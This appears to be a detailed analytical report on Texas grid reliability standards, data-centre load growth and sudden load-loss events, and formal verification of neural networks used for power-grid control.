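| 50% | 12.5% | 2.7% | 0.13 |
| 85% | 7.25% | 0.4% | 0.10 |

Preventing 85 percent of the extra failures removes about 97 percent of the shortage risk on the cold day, because a shortage requires several failures at once. A model that assumes this level of prevention can include severe freezes and still show little added risk from them.

For the 2026 assessment, ERCOT proposed keeping the 85 percent in ordinary cold but reducing it in extreme cold. ERCOT (2026) reports that seven of the 12 commenters who addressed the change opposed it, and that a few suggested raising the starting figure to as much as 95 percent.

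The model also used to set every weather-related outage at ten hours. ERCOT's *Supply Analysis Working Group (SAWG) September 2025 Update to WMS* (2025) reports that the model now uses seven possible lengths for each unit, based on past outages. The change made little difference to the results in runs that assumed weatherization. Weatherization may already have removed most of the outages whose length could matter, so the test does not show whether outage length would matter in a storm that overwhelms weatherization.

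In 2023 ERCOT gave 42 weather years equal weight when calculating risk. It has since proposed giving recent years more weight, to account for more volatile weather. Although 2011, 2013, 2021 and 2023 would count for more, the calculated risk would fall because the freezes of 1983 and 1989 would count for less. Nine of the 11 commenters opposed the method. Some wanted meteorologists to estimate the probabilities, and others wanted to adjust only the most extreme years.

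An earlier ERCOT study had found the opposite effect. Using only the last 15 years of weather raised the reserve margin at which investors would stop building by one percentage point, and Hobbs expected a similar increase in the margin needed to meet the one-day-in-ten-years standard. The results may differ because the freezes of the 1980s matter much more once plants in the model fail in the cold. A planner who considers recent weather more relevant can't tell from that alone whether the requirement should go up or down.

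The worst storms in ERCOT's weather years, the 1989 storm and Uri, fell in December and February, while January is usually the coldest month. ERCOT therefore also changed its model to include each storm twice, once on its original dates and once shifted, with the 1989 storm ten days later and Uri 21 days earlier. Each version gets half the normal weight, which moves some of the storms' risk to January without making them more common.

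The model does not represent gas pipelines explicitly. Past fuel shortages affect the fitted outage rates, but the model can't simulate a power cut that stops a gas compressor and so disables another power plant. It also treats Texas as a single zone in which power can reach every customer. A 2022 study found that when limits on internal power lines are included, Texas would need another 3,000 to 4,000 MW of well-placed generation to keep LOLE at 0.1. ERCOT has built an eight-zone version but proposed to use it only for information, not to decide whether Texas meets the standard.

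### The first assessment

In a trial run presented in January 2026, before the official assessment, ERCOT's consultants estimated that Texas would need 15,000 MW of perfect capacity, meaning plants that never fail, to meet all three limits that year, according to ERCOT's *Supply Analysis Working Group (SAWG) February 2025 Update to WMS* (2026). That is about 16 percent of the summer peak ERCOT then forecast. Supplying it with ordinary gas turbines would take about 25,000 MW of them at the 59 percent credit PJM gives, though their credit in Texas could differ.

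The trial had no legal force, but ERCOT used the trial's simulations to give NERC provisional target reserve margins of 22 percent for summer and 20 percent for winter, replacing the previous target of 13.75 percent. In Warnken's 2024 example, a margin of 18.46 percent was enough to achieve an LOLE of 0.1.

The official assessment also needs a figure for the load that utilities can safely rotate. After asking the companies that operate the local grids, ERCOT proposed 13,988 MW for 2026. By ERCOT's rule of thumb, rotating that much load would leave about 3.5 million homes without power at any one time. The cuts during Uri were 6,000 MW larger. For 2029 ERCOT proposed 14,509 MW, scaling the 2026 figure by expected load growth. That is an increase of only 3.7 percent in three years, whereas in December 2025 ERCOT forecast that the summer peak would rise by 36 percent over the same period. Most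 commenters accepted the 2026 figure, but several questioned the one for 2029, partly because rules on cutting off large customers could change how much load is available to rotate.

The load forecast then delayed the assessment. In March, 14 of the 15 commenters preferred to wait for an updated forecast. On 18 June the commission told ERCOT to base this forecast on large customers whose projects were well advanced. ERCOT (2026) expected to identify these customers by mid-August, but on 3 August the governor ordered an audit of data centres seeking to connect to the grid. ERCOT postponed its classification of these projects to 31 August, and on that day ERCOT's *Delayed Issuance of Batch Zero Conditional Classifications* (2026) announced a further delay.

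The final classification must come before the load forecast, and the forecast before the assessment. ERCOT (2026) planned to file its audit report on 10 December and present it to the commission a week later. On that timetable, no official result could be available by early December 2026, more than two years after Texas adopted the standard. The best available indication is the January trial, in which the grid fell well short of the standard.

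### Winter Storm Fern

Winter Storm Fern reached Texas on 23 January 2026 and lasted until the 26th. Warnken and Olson (2026) report in *NERC & ERCOT Reliability Assessments* that ERCOT declared a local transmission emergency but ordered no rotating power cuts. Demand peaked at 75,572 MW on the last day, according to preliminary data.

That peak was close to the 76,819 MW that ERCOT estimated for Uri, so Texas met nearly the same demand that had exceeded its supply by 28,000 MW in 2021. This is evidence that the grid handles a cold morning better, but it is weaker evidence that weatherization helped, because the grid had also changed in other ways. Texas had few batteries in 2021, and by May 2026 they were delivering as much as 10,211 MW at once. Batteries can cover a morning peak while frozen plants recover, but they would run out in a shortage as long as Uri.

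Reed and Bennett (2026), in *The Ongoing Winter Reliability Challenge*, credit the weatherization rules with better performance from gas and coal plants in severe weather. They write for the Texas Public Policy Foundation, an advocacy group. Their conclusion is plausible, since inspections and repairs target the failures that disabled plants during Uri. To measure the effect, though, analysts would have to compare the share of plants that failed in each storm at the same wind chill, because whether customers lost power depends on too many other things.

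Fern was probably also a milder test than Uri. Texas has added many customers since 2021, so a similar peak suggests less severe cold. Demand was also about 5,000 MW below the winter record of 80,560 MW, which ERCOT attributes to Winter Storm Kingston in 2025. (Texas RE gives a slightly lower peak for that winter.)

Several commenters argued that Fern contradicts ERCOT's proposal to assume less benefit from weatherization in extreme cold. Their argument holds only for the temperatures that Fern reached. Suppose weatherization prevents 85 percent of failures down to a certain wind chill, and either 85 or 50 percent below it. Storms that stay above that wind chill would cause the same outages in both cases, so even ten of them would not show which figure is right. At the peak of Uri, weather put 30,000 MW out of service, counting wind farms at full output. In a repeat of that storm, preventing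 85 percent of those outages would leave 4,500 MW out of service, while preventing 50 percent would leave 15,000 MW.

Texas has been too reassured by mild storms before, between the 2011 freeze and Uri. ERCOT can still use Fern to check its curve at the wind chills that plants experienced. That check would also improve the estimate for a severe storm if failures increase smoothly as it gets colder, but not if there is a threshold below which pipes freeze or gas wells stop producing.

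## Data centres and the demand forecasts of 2025 and 2026

When a grid's load comes from millions of small customers, most unexpected changes in individual demand cancel out, but a data centre is too big for this to happen. One that draws 1,000 MW uses as much power as 250,000 homes, by ERCOT's rule of thumb, and a single company decides whether and when to build it. In *Large Load Update*, Henry counts 80 proposed sites in Texas that would each draw more than 1,000 MW. ERCOT compares some proposed projects to the state's largest cities.

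Suppose a forecaster expects 10,000 MW of new load from 20 proposed data centres of 1,000 MW, each with an even chance of opening. If the projects are independent, the standard deviation of the total is

1,000 × √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 2,240 MW,

or 22 percent of the expected load. But they aren't independent, since a fall in spending on AI would stop many of them at once. If every pair of projects has a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation rises to 5,800 MW. Better weather data would not reduce it.

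### From connection requests to expected load

A developer who wants power files a request with a utility, stating how many megawatts the site will need and when. Some developers file several requests for one project and build wherever they can get power first. If the requests go to different grids, each operator sees only its own. Other projects open years late or never use all the power they asked for. Forecasters therefore discount the requests:

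expected load = megawatts requested × chance that the site gets built there × chance that it opens on time × share of the requested power that it uses.

Multiplying 10,000 MW of requests by invented values of 40, 60 and 70 percent gives an expected load of 1,680 MW. Raising each value by ten percentage points gives 2,800 MW, two thirds more. Small disagreements about each discount can therefore produce very different forecasts.

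An adequacy study that uses only the expected load can understate risk, even if that expectation is correct, because risk rises steeply with load. Suppose a 100 MW data centre has a 40 percent chance of joining the ten-unit grid used earlier. Adding the expected 40 MW to every peak leaves LOLE at 0.10 days a year, but averaging LOLE over both outcomes gives 0.54. The gap would be smaller on a real grid, whose plants aren't all 100 MW, but planners would still need to simulate both outcomes.

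### The Texas forecast

In April 2026, ERCOT had requests for 445.8 GW of large loads by 2033 (one gigawatt, GW, is 1,000 MW):

| Stage | GW |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 |
| Planning requirements met | 22 |
| Approved to switch on but not operating | 3.2 |
| Operating | 5.9 |

Only 1.3 percent of the total requested was in operation. By late July the requests had grown to about 500 GW. ERCOT (2026) found that 274 GW of this had no qualifying study and about 205 GW was eligible for "Batch Zero", its first joint study of large customers.

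A 2023 state law requires ERCOT's forecasts to include the load that transmission companies report after talking to such customers. ERCOT first showed this load as a separate scenario in May 2024 and later moved it into the main forecast (ERCOT, 2025). ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gives a peak of 278,003 MW in 2029 and 367,790 MW in 2032. The 2032 figure is four times the record set in July 2026, and ERCOT wrote that few stakeholders considered it credible for market planning.

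ERCOT offered the state commission two ways to adjust the forecast. It could calculate what share of the data centres and similar sites due to open by March 2026 had done so and discount future projects accordingly, or it could count only the projects that qualified in Batch Zero. ERCOT recommended Batch Zero because its criteria had received more scrutiny, and the commission agreed.

The adjusted forecast counts the most mature projects, called "base load". Depending on how a project qualifies, its developer may have to declare that it has ordered equipment with long delivery times, signed a building contract and confirmed who will use the site. Developers must also disclose similar requests, which helps ERCOT find duplicates. In the audit that the governor ordered in August, ERCOT planned to inspect some sites and disqualify projects that failed verification or whose developers did not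 respond. Such a forecast is less likely to include data centres that will never be built, but it could be too low for later years, since the developer of a site due to open in 2032 may not have ordered equipment yet.

That audit has delayed both the adjusted forecast and the 2026 reliability assessment, so the adjusted forecast can't yet be compared directly with the planning forecast. For a preliminary submission to NERC, ERCOT (2026) reused the large-load figures from its 2025 adjusted forecast. Applying the 36 percent growth that ERCOT projected in December 2025 to the discounted 2026 forecast of 94,610 MW gives a rough substitute for the adjusted peak of about 129,000 MW in 2029, less than half of the planning forecast.

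The choice of load forecast matters because the assessment must cover 2029. *ERCOT Operations* (Butler, 2026) gives the capacity expected for summer 2026 as about 104,850 MW. If load reached 278,003 MW, Texas would miss its reliability standard by so much that assumptions about weatherization or weather years would hardly matter. At 129,000 MW, the result would depend on how many plants and batteries open by 2029, and those assumptions could determine whether Texas meets the standard.

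### NERC's outlook for ten years and for one winter

NERC's 2025 long-term assessment found risks of inadequate supply in 13 of 23 areas over the next decade. Utility Dive's *Reliability* reports that summer peak demand across the continent's high-voltage grid is forecast to rise by 24 percent in ten years, with data centres accounting for most of the increase. Texas RE's summary of the assessment also mentions a 69 percent increase over the previous year's summer forecast. This figure must refer to the projected growth in the peak, because the peak itself is forecast to rise by only 24 percent.

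In Texas, NERC found the greatest risk on summer evenings, around 9 p.m., and on winter mornings and evenings. The usual reserve margin for summer afternoons showed no deficiency. Most data centres run through the night, so they add load after sunset, when solar panels produce nothing and batteries have to replace their output.

NERC's winter assessment, published on 18 November 2026, was more reassuring. *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner) reports that NERC expected demand to rise in 21 of the 23 regions but put none of them at high risk. Quebec, the Canadian Maritimes and parts of the US Southeast were at elevated risk, and New England had limited gas supplies. *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026) also reports that the grid was entering the winter in a better position.

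The winter and ten-year assessments are compatible. A data centre that will draw power in January is already connected or nearly finished, so the winter forecast depends little on guesses about which projects developers will build, and much more on the weather. Much of the growth forecast in the ten-year assessment depends on those guesses.

### Whether the forecasts are inflated

Critics have good evidence that the largest forecasts are too high. Most of the Texas requests have no completed study, and there may not be enough power for the rest. According to Wilden (2026), in *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*, the consultancy Ascend Analytics calculated that more than 80 percent of new large loads seeking a connection will lack matching generation by 2030. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argues in *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026)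 that Texas will not approve all of the loads in ERCOT's December 2025 outlook. The group has an interest in how many power plants Texas builds, but ERCOT had also concluded that its planning forecast needed adjusting.

ERCOT had already warned that, in its worst-case scenario, demand could exceed supply from the summer of 2026 onward. CBS News' *Texas' power grid could fall short of demand by 2026, ERCOT says* (2025) reported that some experts considered the assumptions flawed and too pessimistic.

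The summer of 2026 allows a partial check. Texas Scorecard, a partisan news site, reported three further estimates from an ERCOT filing, which can be compared with the July record of 91,100 MW:

| Estimate for the 2026 peak | MW | Difference from the July record |
|---|---|---|
| All the large load that transmission companies vouched for | 102,624 | +13% |
| A quarter of that load | 94,610 | +4% |
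| Connected sites grow as fast as planned | 98,086 | +8% |
| Connected sites grow more slowly | 90,500 | −1% |
| Planned growth plus 15 GW of newly reported projects | 112,000 | +23% |

ERCOT had called a peak above 98,000 MW unlikely. The discounted forecasts came much closer to the actual peak than the full ones did. But one summer isn't enough to tell whether a discount of three quarters is right, because weather also moves the peak by thousands of megawatts.

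Texas peak forecasts made a few months ahead were too low in 2023 and 2024. For 2023, Texas RE (2026) lists a 50/50 forecast of 82,307 MW and an actual peak of 85,508 MW, almost 4 percent higher. The 2024 forecast was 0.5 percent too low. These results are little evidence of how accurate a forecast for 2032 will be, because planners already know which large customers are connected when they make these forecasts each spring.

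There is also strong evidence that the growth is real. Walton (2026), in *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*, reported that CenterPoint, a Texas utility, expects its load to grow by 50 percent by the end of 2029, largely because of data centres. In its August update, ERCOT listed 23 large loads, totalling 8,833 MW, that might first connect in the first half of 2027. That is more than all the large loads operating in April 2026. Utility Dive reported that average load in Texas in the week ending 22 August was 10 percent higher than in any week of summer 2025, although persistent heat contributed.

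Dominion, the Virginia utility that serves the world's largest cluster of data centres, had contracts for more than 48 GW of data-centre load in December 2025, according to the trade site Baxtel. The summer peak in its area rose from 21,993 MW in 2023 to 25,192 MW in 2026. That increase of about 3,200 MW is a lot for one utility to supply in three years, and data centres accounted for most of it, but it is only about a fifteenth of the contracted load. Planners who used the contracts as a forecast for the next few years would have greatly overestimated demand.

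Underestimating load is usually more dangerous than overestimating it. An operator can avoid part of that danger with data centres by refusing to connect a site until there is enough power, but it cannot delay the demand caused by a heat wave.

### The loss of 3,800 MW in Virginia

Data centres can also disrupt a grid within seconds. On the morning of 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of them in northern Virginia stopped drawing power from PJM's grid after a fault on a single line, the largest event of this kind that PJM has experienced. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, gives the preliminary findings:

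- **7:56:09.** A wire pulled loose on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had caused overheating. Relays disconnected the line within a twentieth of a second, as designed.
- **7:56:09 to 7:56:30.** Automatic equipment reconnected the line several times in case the fault had cleared. It hadn't, so the relays disconnected the line again each time.
- **7:56:33.** Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. With less load on the lines, voltage rose.
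- **7:57:40.** The high voltage caused another 1,099 MW to switch.

The two losses add up to slightly more than the estimated total, and PJM's own readings show nearly the whole drop by 7:56:45, so the final investigation may revise these times.

PJM's load fell by almost 4 percent, and frequency rose to 60.092 Hz. Operators reduced generation and lowered the voltage, and the imbalance was back within limits in nine minutes. The data centres returned within half an hour. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, but the chair of its operating committee said the data centres were disconnecting too early, since relays had cleared the fault normally.

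### Why the sites left together

A data centre has batteries and backup generators because even a brief loss of power can stop its computers. When the voltage dips, its control equipment switches to the batteries. This protects the data centre, but if hundreds of data centres switch at once, the grid suddenly has far too much generation.

NERC's *Incident Review* explains how this happened in an earlier event, on 10 July 2024, when about 1,500 MW of data centres disconnected from the eastern grid. A failed lightning arrester and repeated attempts to reconnect the affected line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Some of the data centres had equipment that counted dips and, typically after three within a minute, moved the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first,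 and stayed off the grid for hours.

The first loss in July 2026 also came after several failed reconnections, which fits the same explanation, though the preliminary findings don't mention counters.

Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that companies copied the same designs from one campus to the next. Each setting was sensible for its own building. But suppose a grid has 40 sites of 100 MW, and each has a 5 percent chance of disconnecting after a fault. The expected loss is 200 MW. If the sites disconnect independently, the chance of losing at least 1,000 MW is about 1 in 50,000. If they all have the same settings and experience the same voltage dip, the expected loss is still 200 MW, but there is a 5 percent chance of losing the full 4,000 MW.

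### The 3,200 MW limit in Texas

A loss of this size would be more dangerous in Texas, because its grid is much smaller than the eastern one and the same surplus would raise its frequency more. ERCOT estimates that losing more than 3,200 MW of load at once would risk frequency instability, and the Virginia event exceeded that limit.

Cheng (2026), in *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, simulated faults at 147 points on the Texas grid, with about 20 GW of large loads connected. Four groups of sites could each exceed the limit:

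| Group | Approved capacity (MW) | Simulated loss (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| North and North Central 1 | 6,684 | 5,957 |
| North and North Central 2 | 6,510 | 5,791 |
| West 1 | 5,760 | 5,438 |
| West 2 | 6,141 | 5,914 |

The capacities add up to about 25 GW, so some sites must belong to more than one group.

ERCOT's June notice, *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026), states that the study assumed every site was running at its full approved capacity. Each group was actually drawing less than 3,200 MW. But if the same share of each group's load disconnects at lower consumption, the groups would reach the limit at about 54 to 59 percent of the simulated level, and ERCOT may then have to restrict how much power they use.

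*PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026) concludes that transmission upgrades would be ineffective for most of the faults tested, and that paying for a rapid cut in generation would not work either. The more direct solution is to require data centres to stay connected during brief dips, which engineers call ride-through. Texas approved such a rule in July 2026, but it exempts most existing sites and many that will open soon.

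ERCOT also needs to know how each new site will behave. By August, it had reviewed 290 computer models of large loads and found only about 18 percent acceptable on first review. A study that uses a wrong model may not show that a group of sites would disconnect together.

### NERC's Level 3 alert

NERC (2026) reports that data centres and similar loads have disconnected unexpectedly from both the eastern and Texas grids since 2022, and that planning studies predicted none of the losses it analysed. NERC recommended precautions in September 2025. Companies' responses showed that most lacked adequate procedures, so NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest, on 4 May 2026.

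NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) sets out seven actions for grid operators, planners and transmission owners. They should collect the settings of each data centre's backup equipment, study which faults could disconnect many sites, and prevent such losses when relays clear a fault normally. They should also reassess a site when its use changes, test new sites with voltage 10 percent above and below normal, install fault recorders, and arrange direct communication with data centres.

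Companies only had to acknowledge the alert and report back by 3 August. The actions themselves were not mandatory, although some headlines described them that way, and NERC states that it will not penalize anyone for failing to carry them out. FERC ordered NERC to submit the first binding rules by 31 December 2026, but Wharton does not expect minimum ride-through requirements until 2027.

### Cutting load on request

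The equipment that lets a data centre leave the grid without warning could also help in a shortage. If half of the 5,900 MW of large loads operating in Texas in April could switch to backup power, that would free 2,950 MW. By comparison, ERCOT declares its first emergency level when reserves fall below 2,500 MW.

Shortages should also be rare enough to make it practical for data centres to cut their use during them. At 0.1 shortage days a year, with four hours of shortage on each, a site would have to cut its use for an average of only 24 minutes a year. A data centre that could reliably do so would need little new generating capacity, but it would also have to manage much longer shortages. PJM's worst simulated winter day had 18 hours of shortage, and Winter Storm Uri lasted for days.

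Butler describes several ways for ERCOT to reduce large customers' electricity use. Some customers already sell reserves and let ERCOT control their consumption directly. Others have contracts to cut their use within 10 or 30 minutes. A planned programme would ask volunteers to reduce their load before an emergency if reserves fell below 3,100 MW and seemed unlikely to recover within half an hour. ERCOT is also building software to send instructions to large loads. The first version covers only sites beside power plants, and a later one is planned to cover sites with backup generation for at least half their load. Skinner reports that grid operators nationally can ask the Department of Energy for emergency authority to order data centres onto backup generators as a last resort.

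Butler explains the mechanisms but does not report how much load data centres have cut when asked. PJM rates customers' promised cuts at about 90 percent of their nominal size, but that rating comes from a simulation and covers all kinds of customers. During Winter Storm Uri, before most of the current wave of data centres, standby customers in Texas cut more than 1,400 MW.

The Virginia events provide some physical evidence. Backup systems took over about 3,800 MW for up to half an hour in 2026, and a large part of the 1,500 MW for hours in 2024. But both events happened on summer days, and nobody had asked for the cuts. The events don't show whether diesel generators would start in severe cold, or whether their owners could get more fuel after a day or two. If many sites use the same generators and fuel suppliers, their backup could also fail together.

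Operators would also have to control the timing of the cuts and the return. In Texas, removing 4,000 MW at once would exceed the 3,200 MW limit, so ERCOT would need to spread the cuts over several minutes. The sites would also have to return gradually, because a sudden increase of thousands of megawatts could use up the reserves that the cuts had preserved.

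## AI systems for grid control and the guarantees offered for them

Gradually reconnecting thousands of megawatts of data centres to a grid, while batteries charge and millions of thermostats respond to the heat, takes more decisions than a person can make. Engineers long ago automated some grid decisions with governors and relays, which act within seconds and follow fixed rules that an engineer can read. A neural network learns its rule from examples, and reading its weights does not show what it will do in conditions absent from those examples, so researchers have looked for ways to prove limits on its behaviour.

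### Forecasts, advice and control

In 2026, operators use AI mainly to forecast load and advise staff. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* reports that California's grid operator, CAISO, worked with the software company OATI to add generative AI to its outage management system because staff spent many hours reviewing outage information. The tool helps staff process that information but does not run the grid.

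Laboratories and companies are building similar assistants. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents two from the US laboratory formerly called NREL: eGridGPT, a language model for grid operators, and a tool that helps them interpret alarms. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes AI agents that run the simulations operators need for scheduling and reliability checks. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an assistant that runs a utility's existing analysis software and briefs its operators.

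Software that only advises operators can still cause harm. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* warns that one wrong recommendation can cascade into an outage. In an emergency like Winter Storm Uri, operators have only minutes to act and little time to check a recommendation, so following it is not much different from letting the software act.

Learned software that acts on its own is still rare in grid control. *Market Insight*, from the consultancy Verdantix, reports growing use of AI in forecasting and planning but limited use in real-time autonomous control. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* says that system operators have not adopted learned controllers for small grid devices, such as electric cars and heat pumps, because these controllers lack safety guarantees.

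### The three parts of a guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what such a guarantee would need. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks the AI against the specification within the model, and produces either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure:

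probability, according to the world model, that the AI violates the specification ≤ *p*.

A reliability target has the same form, with the planners' simulation in place of the world model and 0.1 days a year in place of *p*.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Ordinary tests are near the bottom, because testers can miss a serious failure. The strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the range of possible situations it has not covered. At level 9, it gives an upper bound on the true probability, relative to the model.

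A safety specification for a grid is hard to write. "No customer ever loses power" is impossible to satisfy in a severe shortage, when the safe action is to shed load. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives a more careful example, which requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. Suppose a controller sheds load to prevent a collapse, and the cuts are certain to harm somebody. If the grid had a 1 percent chance of surviving without the cuts, the controller would exceed the limit a hundredfold. It could shed load only when collapse was almost certain, which is too late for a grid operator.

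### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple wrote that specification for a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme set out to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that check whether other AI systems stay within agreed limits. Electricity was one of the leading candidates for their use. Dalrymple listed real-time dispatch, demand forecasting, updating network models and planning transmission lines as possible uses. He also wanted models from different fields to work together, for example to represent how a lockdown changes demand on a power grid.

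ARIA (2024) put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion for 2022–23, so even a small improvement could pay for the research. The call for applications offered £5.4 million for ten teams, with another £8.4 million planned for a second phase (ARIA, 2024).

Oxford's SAGEflex project, funded by ARIA, ran from February 2025 to May 2026. It used reinforcement learning to coordinate large numbers of small devices. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two main results: a training method that accounts for network limits, and a proposal for data centres to steady the grid's frequency by capping the power of their processors.

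The programme then changed direction. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had advanced faster than he expected, so models would soon acquire many of the skills ARIA had planned to pay for. ARIA cancelled an £18 million machine-learning project and later dropped the second phase of applications to physical systems. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, puts cybersecurity first and keeps energy as a later possibility. The current call for proposals is for verified security software.

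Grids may still benefit, since Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for connections that electricity grids and other infrastructure now run over the internet. But even a firewall that blocks every intruder does not guarantee that the commands passing through it are safe. ARIA abandoned grid control for reasons other than a failed proof, and it has not shown a gatekeeper running a grid.

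### Turning a neural network into a mixed-integer program

The most developed proofs about AI on grids concern optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest combination of generator outputs that meets the load without overloading a plant or a line. Operators have to repeat it constantly as load and wind change. A neural network can learn to approximate the solutions and produce them far faster, but it may assign a generator more output than the generator can deliver.

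Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, first applied formal verification to networks that classify the state of a grid as safe or unsafe. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, extended it to networks that choose generator outputs. Their networks use a standard kind of neuron that passes on a positive input and replaces a negative one with zero:

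*y* = max(*z*, 0).

This rule has a corner at zero, which a linear program cannot represent. Adding a switch *b* that must be either 0 or 1 solves the problem. If *z* always lies between *L* (negative) and *U* (positive), four inequalities reproduce the neuron exactly:

*y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *z*, *y* ≤ *U* × *b*, *y* ≤ *z* − *L* × (1 − *b*).

When *b* = 0, the constraints force *y* to be zero and allow only inputs of zero or less. When *b* = 1, they force *y* to equal *z*. The whole network becomes a mixed-integer linear program, which is a list of linear inequalities with, in this case, one switch per neuron. A solver can then search for the load that causes the largest violation.

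An invented network with a single neuron shows the search. A cheap generator can produce at most 80 MW, and load *d* ranges from 60 to 100 MW. The network sets the generator's output to

*g* = *d* − 0.9 × max(*d* − 78, 0),

and a second generator supplies the rest. With the switch at 0, load is at most 78 MW and so is the output, which is within the limit. With the switch at 1, the output is 0.1 × *d* + 70.2, which reaches 80.2 MW when load is 100 MW. Those are all the cases, so the worst violation over the whole range is exactly 0.2 MW.

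The networks that Venzke and colleagues tested had 150 neurons, each either on or off, which gives about 10⁴⁵ combinations. A solver avoids checking every combination by calculating limits for whole groups of them and discarding any group that cannot contain the worst case. On a laptop, preparing the program took 3.4 minutes on average, and finding the worst violations took another 1.4 minutes.

The table shows how far the networks exceeded generator limits on four standard test grids. Each figure is an average over five trained networks. A bus is a point where lines, plants or customers connect.

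| Test grid | Maximum load (MW) | Worst violation in 100,000 examples (MW) | Worst violation over the whole range (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 1,251 | 4 | 24 |
| 118 buses | 4,242 | 149 | 998 |
| 162 buses | 7,239 | 228 | 1,563 |
| 300 buses | 23,526 | 475 | 3,659 |

On the largest grid, the average violation in test examples was only 15 MW. Across generators and lines on all seven test grids, the calculated worst-case violation averaged 6.7 times the largest violation in the examples. Random examples miss the worst cases because these lie at the edges of the loads' ranges, and few examples have many loads near an edge at once. If loads vary independently and uniformly, the chance that 20 given loads are all in the outer fifth of their ranges is 0.2²⁰, or about 1 in 95 trillion.

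One shortcut weakens the claim that the result is exact. Venzke and colleagues fixed about 56 percent of the neurons as on or off because they never changed state in the examples. But a neuron that stayed off in 100,000 examples might turn on at some other load, and a program that holds it off would never check that load. The result is a guarantee for the original network only if the fixed neurons never switch anywhere in the range.

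### Outside the range

Venzke and colleagues let each load vary between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum. They left out higher loads because the power-flow problem often has no solution at those loads without load shedding. The proof therefore covers ordinary operation but not the loads at which a shortage may begin. In the invented example, a load of 120 MW raises the violation from 0.2 to 2.2 MW, which is outside the proof because it covers only loads up to 100 MW.

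Grids sometimes operate outside the ranges that planners consider, as the Texas grid did during Winter Storm Uri. The proof also assumes that every line stays in service, so it would have to be repeated for each grid arrangement that could result from a storm bringing lines down.

Venzke and colleagues cut every worst case on three test grids to less than a fifth of its original size by training networks on a wider range of loads (60 to 100 percent) than they checked (68 to 92 percent). To get the same benefit at 100 percent, they would have to train on still higher loads, where the power-flow problem often has no solution for the networks to imitate.

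The range can also be too broad. It allows one town to use 60 percent of its maximum while the next town uses 100 percent on the same hot afternoon. A worst case that depends on such a combination may never occur. Excluding these combinations would require a model of how towns' loads vary together, and that model could be wrong in a heat wave.

### Larger grids and alternating current

Venzke and colleagues used a linear approximation of power flow that ignores changes in voltage. The full equations for alternating current multiply voltages together, which makes an exact search much harder. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) cites an earlier study that could not find the worst line overload on a 39-bus grid within five hours.

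*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) scaled to a 793-bus grid by calculating limits on the worst violation instead of its exact value. The method encloses each neuron's bent curve between straight lines and carries the resulting limits through the network. The final limit never understates the worst violation but can be far too high. In the one-neuron example, *y* ≥ *z* and *y* ≥ 0 are both correct lower limits for the neuron, but the first gives a worst violation of 0.2 MW and the second gives 20 MW.

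They also added these limits to the training, so that a network scored worse if its guaranteed limits were high. After training, they tightened the limits by dividing the problem into smaller cases until a time limit ran out. These are results for a network that predicts the voltage at every point of the 793-bus grid, where 1 is normal voltage:

| | Ordinary training | Training with the limits |
|---|---|---|
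| Largest voltage violation in 5,000 tests | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Guaranteed limit on the violation | 53.0 | 0.35 |
| Average share of each load's active power matched | 89.5% | 84.9% |

The guaranteed limit fell by a factor of 150, while the worst violation in the tests increased. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from making the network easier to analyse, and the tests do not show that its voltages became safer. The true worst case of the second network is between 0.05 and 0.35. Even 0.05 matters if voltage is already at its limit, and Giraud and colleagues accept that 0.35 may be too high for widespread use. *E-Globe* (2026) presents a general method for narrowing such a gap from both sides, which would help show whether a high limit comes from a dangerous network or a crude calculation.

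The last row of the table shows that the match between generation and load got worse at individual loads, which the voltage limits do not capture. Across the whole grid, the two still matched to within about 1.3 percent. Giraud and colleagues also tested networks that choose only generator settings and leave the rest to a conventional calculation. These always met the load but gained less speed. They were 40 to 140 times as fast as an ordinary solver, while the voltage networks were up to 60,000 times as fast. Giraud and colleagues could not give guarantees for these networks' line flows.

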